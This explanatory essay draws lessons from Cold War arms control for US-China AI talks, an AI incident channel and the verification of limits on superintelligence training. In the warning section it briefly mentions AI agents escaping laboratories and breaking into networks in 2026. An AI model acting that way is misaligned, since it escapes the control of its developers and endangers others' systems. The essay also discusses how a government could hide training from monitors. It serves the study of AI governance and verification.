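| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Much less fallout, but the superpowers carried out about twice as many tests afterwards as before, all underground |
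| SALT I interim agreement, May 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Both sides fitted more warheads to each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The parties scrapped 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned one |
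| START I, July 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Both sides met the limits by 2001 |
| New START, April 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked in 1986 at about 70,300 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025. Russia had about 5,460, the United States 5,180 and China 600.

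The treaties explain only part of this fall. Most of the cuts came after the Cold War, when neither government wanted so many weapons. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through parallel public promises, without a treaty or inspectors. START I and New START limited the warheads on missiles and bombers, but did not require either side to destroy the ones it removed. The treaties' more distinctive benefit was predictability, because a planner who knows the other side's limit and can check compliance has less reason to prepare for the worst.

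SALT I limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could photograph missile silos but not the inside of a missile's nose cone. Under a limit of 1,000 missiles, a country could have 1,000 warheads or, with ten on each missile, 10,000. Both sides responded by putting more warheads on their missiles. A cap on AI chips could similarly fail to limit AI capabilities, because better training methods can produce more capable systems with the same chips.

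The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. Large arsenals made small violations nearly useless, but a treaty on superintelligence might lack that margin of safety.

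New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump instead called for a new, modernised treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This promise is weaker than the treaty because neither side has to report its numbers or admit inspectors. Trump has also wanted China to join nuclear talks, but China has refused, pointing out that its arsenal is far smaller.

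### When did rivals agree?

The agreements of 1963 followed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis the previous October. During the crisis, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his urgent reports home by commercial telegram. He recalled handing them to a bicycle messenger and hoping he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Within ten months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on the hotline and the test ban.

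They did not need equal forces to do this, since the United States had roughly 28,000 warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Limits on the weapons themselves did not come until 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and each side knew it could not escape destruction in a nuclear war.

Each side also had to be able to check that the other was complying. In the test-ban talks, American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year to tell underground tests from earthquakes, while the Soviet side would accept no more than three. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

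These are only a few cases, and crises did not always lead to treaties. The Berlin crisis of 1961 produced none. The false alarms and war scares of 1983 came four years before the INF Treaty, which owed at least as much to Gorbachev's rise to power. A frightening crisis seems to help governments quickly reach agreements that require them to give up little. Before the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons, they also needed rough equality, shared vulnerability and a way to check compliance.

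### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals that both build more weapons can end up poorer and no safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to build fewer because the transparency needed to reveal cheating can also reveal military secrets.

The argument can be put as an inequality. Let *S* be what a state saves by arming less, *t* the least transparency that would satisfy its rival, and *E*(*t*) the security it loses by revealing that much. The state should agree only if

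*E*(*t*) < *S*.

The inequality has to hold for both sides. Stricter inspection makes cheating harder but raises *E*, so there may be no level of inspection that is strict enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the inspectors, who might have exposed its weakness to Iran or helped the United States attack Saddam Hussein's security forces. American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on those forces, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of them.

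In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Soviet long-range forces were much weaker than many Americans feared, and photographs would have revealed that weakness and shown the United States where to aim. The Soviet Union later had much less to lose by allowing such photographs, because American satellites could photograph its missile sites without its permission. By 1972 it also had so many well-protected missiles that an enemy could not destroy them all even if it knew where they were.

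The theory does not explain every failure, because some governments want superiority and would reject a limit even if inspection carried no risk. But it suggests which AI agreements are achievable. American and Chinese officials can explain how they test a model for hacking ability without handing over the model or its scores. A limit on how capable models may become would require much closer inspection and bring the wide exposure that Vaynman and Volpe warned of.

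### Talks on AI from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the commitment in their official accounts of the meeting. The commitment was narrow. It set no rules for AI that detects attacks or advises a president, and neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. It was still an achievement, because four months earlier China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

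The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The freeze ended with Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

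The presidents also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Cold War negotiators used "strategic stability" for a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first, but the term was much vaguer at the Beijing summit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. Liu calls this "a mutually useful ambiguity".

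Preparations for the next summit exposed more distrust. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that they expected tighter American controls whatever happened in the talks. The two sides nevertheless met in New York in September. China's commerce ministry described this as their first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Chinese state television (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Both men are economic officials, whereas diplomats and soldiers conducted most Cold War arms control.

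Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

### One dialogue, two names

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise match closely. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the dialogue could cover anything from chatbots to drones. Neither government has announced that it will negotiate limits on superintelligence as strategists use the word.

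The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government has not adopted the term in its own statements. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the next day, refers only to artificial intelligence. The difference matters little while the two sides are only exchanging views, but in a binding agreement it could cause the kind of honest dispute over wording that Dunn described, because each government could rely on its own text to decide which systems the agreement covered.

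### What happened in November?

The November exchange had no public date for weeks. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

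When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Xinhua mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and Bessent did not describe a separate session, its delegates or anything they exchanged in his published remarks after the trip. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised talks. There is no public confirmation that any other talks took place.

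Two days before the summit, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

### The incident channel and the hotline

Berkowitz notes that some observers have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, linking Washington and Moscow by a cable through London and Scandinavia. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and left translators less room for error. Operators tested the link every hour.

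The incident channel has a different purpose, closer to that of an agreement on nuclear accidents that the superpowers signed in September 1971.

| | 1963 hotline | 1971 accidents agreement | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is connected** | The two heads of government | The same, over the hotline, for urgent messages | Not announced |
| **What they report** | Anything, in an emergency | Possible accidental or unauthorised detonations, unidentified objects on warning systems, and some planned missile launches | "Incidents", with no published definition |
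| **Duty to report** | None | Yes | None announced |
| **Duty to reply** | None, but each government had to deliver messages promptly to its leader | None | None announced |

The hotline worked without a duty to reply because both leaders wanted to avoid a war with each other. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet navy might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

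The United States and China have also had crisis lines since the 1990s, but with less success. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart. Beijing tends to treat such contact as a favour it can withdraw, so it could stop answering an AI channel in the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

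At least one Chinese commentator sees a need for firmer rules. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed an agenda for the November US-China dialogue on AI. The two countries would agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. This would be more demanding than the 1971 agreement, which had no penalties.

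### What a warning is worth

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make this easy to imagine. Suppose Chinese officials find an intruder in a power company's network and think there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government sent it. Washington then explains that an AI agent escaped from a laboratory. It would probably say this whether or not it was guilty. If the probability is 90 per cent for an innocent government and 80 per cent for a guilty one, the officials' estimate should fall only to about 28 per cent.

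An early warning is much more persuasive. Suppose the message arrives before Chinese officials have noticed the intruder. A guilty government would hardly ever expose its own operation, so say there is a 5 per cent chance that it would send the warning. An innocent government might not yet know about the escape, so say the chance is 60 per cent. If the officials receive the warning and then find the intruder, the chance that the attack was deliberate is about 3 per cent.

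The deadline for reporting may therefore matter more than the equipment. A government also cannot send an early warning unless the company responsible tells it promptly. The hotline did not have this problem, because each superpower's own armed forces controlled its nuclear weapons. Unless OpenAI told the American government about its escaped agents long before it told the public, even a perfect link to Beijing would have carried no warning for more than two months.

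Both governments would also have reasons not to report an escape. A report might reveal what an unreleased model can do or which security flaw it used, and the other side could exploit either. This is a smaller version of Coe and Vaynman's problem. The 1971 agreement reduced it by covering only events that might start a nuclear war. An AI channel could similarly start by covering only escaped systems that have entered, or seem likely to enter, the other country's networks.

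### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, the day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a further understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

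A rule about any military decision could cover an air-defence gun that chooses which incoming missile to shoot first, while a rule about starting major operations would let a general approve an offensive and then leave the targeting to machines. No joint text shows which rule the leaders meant, and the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. The 2024 statement was narrower, but both governments published it and its subject was clear.

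Nobody can readily verify any of the three versions. Governments have made unverifiable promises before. In June 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's countries, although either side could have retargeted them within minutes. Such a promise can still be useful because it gives officers a reason to object when a colleague proposes what it forbids, and it gives diplomats a shared starting point, but it does not protect a country whose rival has decided to break it.

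Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes building on the 2024 statement instead. He would extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses to forbid. His approach seems better because a short list of forbidden uses would leave less room for dispute than a promise about military decisions in general.

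### How far could the talks go?

The strategist Colin Gray made the classic sceptical argument about arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that the hostility that makes states need an agreement also prevents them from reaching a useful one, so treaties succeed mainly when rivals no longer need them. The large nuclear cuts after 1991 support his argument, but the ABM Treaty does not fit it well, because it limited an expensive competition in the middle of the Cold War, when both governments still expected decades of rivalry.

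Sceptics can find more recent evidence in American policy. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the leaders met.

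China has its own conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and scientific exchange. An American negotiator might hear this warning as a demand to relax export controls, which Washington regards as its main advantage.

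Supporters of the talks do not expect a grand bargain. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow work on shared risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make stability more durable than if it rested on the friendship between two leaders.

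The supporters have the better case for the steps now under discussion, because these have few drawbacks. An unused hotline does little harm, and one accurate warning could prevent a war. The Cold War gives much less reason to expect a limit on the most capable systems soon. Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead and that China's chip makers are "probably many years behind". American leaders held similar beliefs about the bomb in 1946 and about their missiles in the early 1960s, and they did not accept limits on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union had caught up.

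## Could a limit on superintelligence be verified?

American and Chinese officials have so far discussed steps that need little checking, such as warning each other about incidents. A limit on how capable AI may become would need far more checking, because each government would suspect the other of building a superintelligence in secret. Dunn's demand for near-infallible inspection, in the book by Brodie and colleagues, would apply to such a limit.

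To deter a government from breaking a limit on superintelligence, the chance of detection must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the government's gain if it succeeds and *L* is its loss if caught. Nobody knows what sole possession of a superintelligence would be worth, but the formula helps in judging existing verification systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material. That would deter a government only if its gain from success were less than nine times its loss if caught.

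Secret projects are also harder to catch if they finish quickly. If spies and inspectors together have a 60 per cent chance of exposing a project in each year that it runs, they will expose a three-year project 94 per cent of the time, but a three-month project only 20 per cent of the time. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze argued to the Senate that verification is good enough if it exposes any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. This standard is much easier to meet than Dunn's, as long as small violations do little harm.

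### Counting missiles

The first limits on missiles, in 1972, relied on what diplomats called national technical means, chiefly satellites and radar. The INF Treaty of 1987 and the later START and New START treaties added data exchanges and inspections. In the system Baker describes, each government gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and updated it when it destroyed one. Satellites helped check the list. Inspectors visited declared bases between 10 and 28 times a year, depending on the treaty, mostly to count and measure. At a few missile assembly plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived near the site and watched the exits. They checked anything large enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary, but did not enter the factory.

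Satellites could not see warheads, so START used counting rules that credited every missile of a given type with a fixed number of them. Under New START, inspectors counted the actual warheads. The host opened the front of the missile and draped a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could see how many objects were there but not how they were built. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

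Arms-control verification could miss violations. Suppose one missile in twenty secretly carried extra warheads, and each inspection opened one missile at random. Ten inspections would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a violation, and 28 would have about a 76 per cent chance. The superpowers could accept these odds because their arsenals were so large that small violations gained them almost nothing.

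Baker found no known major failure of the inspection systems in these three treaties. The only accusation of a serious secret violation, which ended the INF Treaty, came 26 years after that treaty took effect. This record is encouraging, but as far as anyone knows, neither side tried the worst violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Inspectors also visited only declared sites, and the two sides relied on satellites and spies to find any secret ones.

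### Baker's case for chips

Baker asked whether states could verify AI treaties as well as they had verified nuclear treaties. He considered only the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips. He also considered only one way to check it, using mechanisms built into the chips. For instance, a chip might keep a log of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Inspectors could compare the log with what the owner had declared.

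For each obstacle he looked for a nuclear precedent that was at least as hard:

- **Secrecy.** Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were.
- **Cost.** By his rough calculations, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.
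- **Lack of precedent.** All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

He concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification with preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data or software, and governments would have to set up a limited early system that they could quickly expand when they had the will.

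Baker makes a good case that governments could tolerate the inspectors, but the inspectors might still miss too much. Even small violations might defeat a treaty on superintelligence, unlike the treaties he uses as precedents.

### Chips and fissile material

Many proposals give chips the role that enriched uranium and plutonium play in nuclear control. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to produce. It illustrates the comparison with a photograph of a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside the nuclear power station that supplies it, and notes that outsiders can detect both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also makes the comparison,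 but points out that chips are not radioactive and have many more uses.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can make it** | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | One Taiwanese company makes almost all the most advanced chips | Anyone with enough chips |
| **What gives it away** | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can wipe off a surface | Heat and electricity use, but only in large numbers | Nothing |
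| **How much matters** | About 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb | Thousands of chips to train a leading model, a few to run it | One copy, about a terabyte |
| **Lawful uses** | Power, medicine, research | Much of the digital economy | Whatever the model can do |
| **Does the amount needed fall?** | Hardly | Several-fold each year | One copy is always enough |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but the world depends on a handful of companies for advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and that only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production.

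The most serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model keeps falling. For a bomb, physics sets a minimum amount of nuclear material. Critics of the IAEA's figures think a skilled designer could manage with an eighth to a half as much material as the agency assumes, but nobody expects the minimum to keep falling every year.

### How small a data centre could inspectors find?

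Koopmanschap and Barten split the verification problem into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, but not the third.

A data centre's computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It may occupy only 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers are unusually large for a building that size. Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test, the software found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

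The next table compares these sizes with two limits on training that appear in AI policy, 10^24 and 10^26 operations. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's maximum at a common level of precision. Real training would vary more than this, especially at the smallest and largest sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Visible to satellites? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
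|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | No | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless somebody hides it | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, and difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1 month |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce the higher limit but not the lower one, 10^24 operations. A data centre just large enough for satellites to find could exceed the lower limit in about three days, and one too small for them to recognise could do so in a month.

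Records of who bought the chips could fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though the data centres it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a site with 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried hard to hide it, and by the table's figures such a site could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

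This is probably too pessimistic about what governments could find, because it rests on public information and a single test of satellite images. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and recruit spies, and a site with 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a sizeable town. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the treaty began. But a hoard of chips that was harmless when governments signed the treaty could become dangerous a few years later.

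### Watching the chips that inspectors can see

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to learn what its chips are doing. With four co-authors, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker returned to the problem two years after his nuclear study. They propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside the chips, which record what the chips run.
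2. Taps on the cables between chips.
3. Sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use, to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by national intelligence agencies.

If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch 98 per cent. But some layers could fail together. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the recruitment of spies. If that disabled all three (layers 4 to 6), the other three would catch only 88 per cent. Those remaining layers are also the ones that do not yet work reliably, and Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round them until engineers make substantial progress.

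Measurement errors could also hide secret work. If power meters are accurate to within 5 per cent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could devote 5,000 of them to such work without an obvious discrepancy. Those 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about six days. Baker and colleagues do not promise to detect a project that small. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which corresponds to roughly 10^25 operations, ten times the strictest limit currently proposed.

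*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method that resembles the monitoring at missile plants. A device computes a short code from each piece of data entering or leaving a data centre, and keeps only the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the data, but would change if anyone altered the data. If inspectors later become suspicious, the owner must show that the declared work would have produced exactly that traffic. Inspectors do not need to trust any chip inside the data centre, but they need to control every exit, as at the missile plants, because an employee could carry a finished model out on a disk.

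*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers don't try to disguise it, but nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who do. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Chip makers might need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Ansari fears that chip production may have spread to more companies by then.

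Current laws avoid these difficulties by trusting developers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari points out that regulators rely on figures the companies report. Self-reporting may work for companies that fear fines, but it would not reassure Washington about a laboratory run by the Chinese army, or Beijing about one run by the Pentagon.

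Ansari argues that inspectors need chips that reveal tampering, much as IAEA seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. This standard is sensible if tampering leads to a response before the violator exceeds the computing limit. With 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have three days.

### A draft treaty

In June 2026 the magazine *Persuasion* published a call for a treaty banning superintelligence. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI had already drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to control it. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, form its first executive council and recruit as many other countries as possible.

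The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only with approval and under supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Some models that people could already download in 2025 had exceeded the upper limit in training. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as many operations. People could still use existing models, because the treaty targets the creation of more capable ones.

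Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. This limit fits the earlier arithmetic, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, but better monitoring devices might later allow fewer visits.

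Developers could still make AI more capable by inventing better methods, so the draft also restricts research. It would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence and work that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track and interview. Inspectors would also examine the permitted training runs, where an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

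Tracking researchers works better against large teams than small ones. Suppose each member of a secret team has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. A team of 200 has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but a team of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

The coalition would first try to enforce the treaty with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project directly. These measures raise *L*, the violator's loss. They could badly hurt a small country, but if the United States or China broke the treaty, the other would face the same risk of war in enforcing it that makes threats of sabotage hard to believe.

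Scher and colleagues also discuss how fast a member could advance after openly leaving the coalition. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The planners of 1946 expected a state that seized atomic plants to need roughly a year to make bombs in quantity. If the coalition scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this so that people could keep using today's AI, and they hope good monitoring and a firm response would make up for the shorter warning.

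Some readers will object that a treaty that tracks researchers and centralises computing would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow and sharing control between countries. They argue that an unchecked race is worse because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the public would live under surveillance long before the surveillance prevented anything.

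### Limits that decay

A limit on computing works only as long as dangerous models need more computing than the limit allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports other estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how the computing needed would fall for a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

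| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but with a sixfold gain each year, an allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below three after one year and below one after two. Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research mainly to prevent this. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. Another such invention could make a treaty ineffective with little warning.

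Recent experience supports their concern. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what AI models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with firm limits on training, and two of them set the limit at 10^27 operations. Those two would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than a tenth of that amount.

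Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude had usually been too high. Claude models are among the most closely studied in the world, so these errors suggest that a foreign government could not enforce a limit without access to the developer's records or chips.

However, limits on chips might slow the decay itself. Many of the experiments researchers run to test new methods need a lot of computing, and Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A treaty that took large clusters away from researchers would probably reduce the sixfold gain, even if some researchers broke the rules. Nobody knows by how much, because all the estimates come from years when laboratories were adding chips as fast as they could.

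Inspectors could test what models can do instead of inferring it from the computing power used. But they would have to know that they were testing the developer's best model, and by the time a test revealed a dangerous ability, the model would already exist.

### Losing the option

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, identifies four ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to: chips could spread too widely to track, better methods could make limits on training ineffective, somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint could become politically impossible. Governments might recover from some of these. For example, a state that refuses inspectors today may admit them after a crisis. But Barnett thinks it is almost impossible to make researchers forget an algorithm or to recall a released model.

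A limit would be hardest to verify after someone had trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem. Cold War inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed by examining its remains, but nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a file is gone, and the training process itself spreads copies across many chips.

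Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a directly harmful successor. By that definition, the last good moment to act may already have passed, since developers use AI coding agents to build AI. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early.

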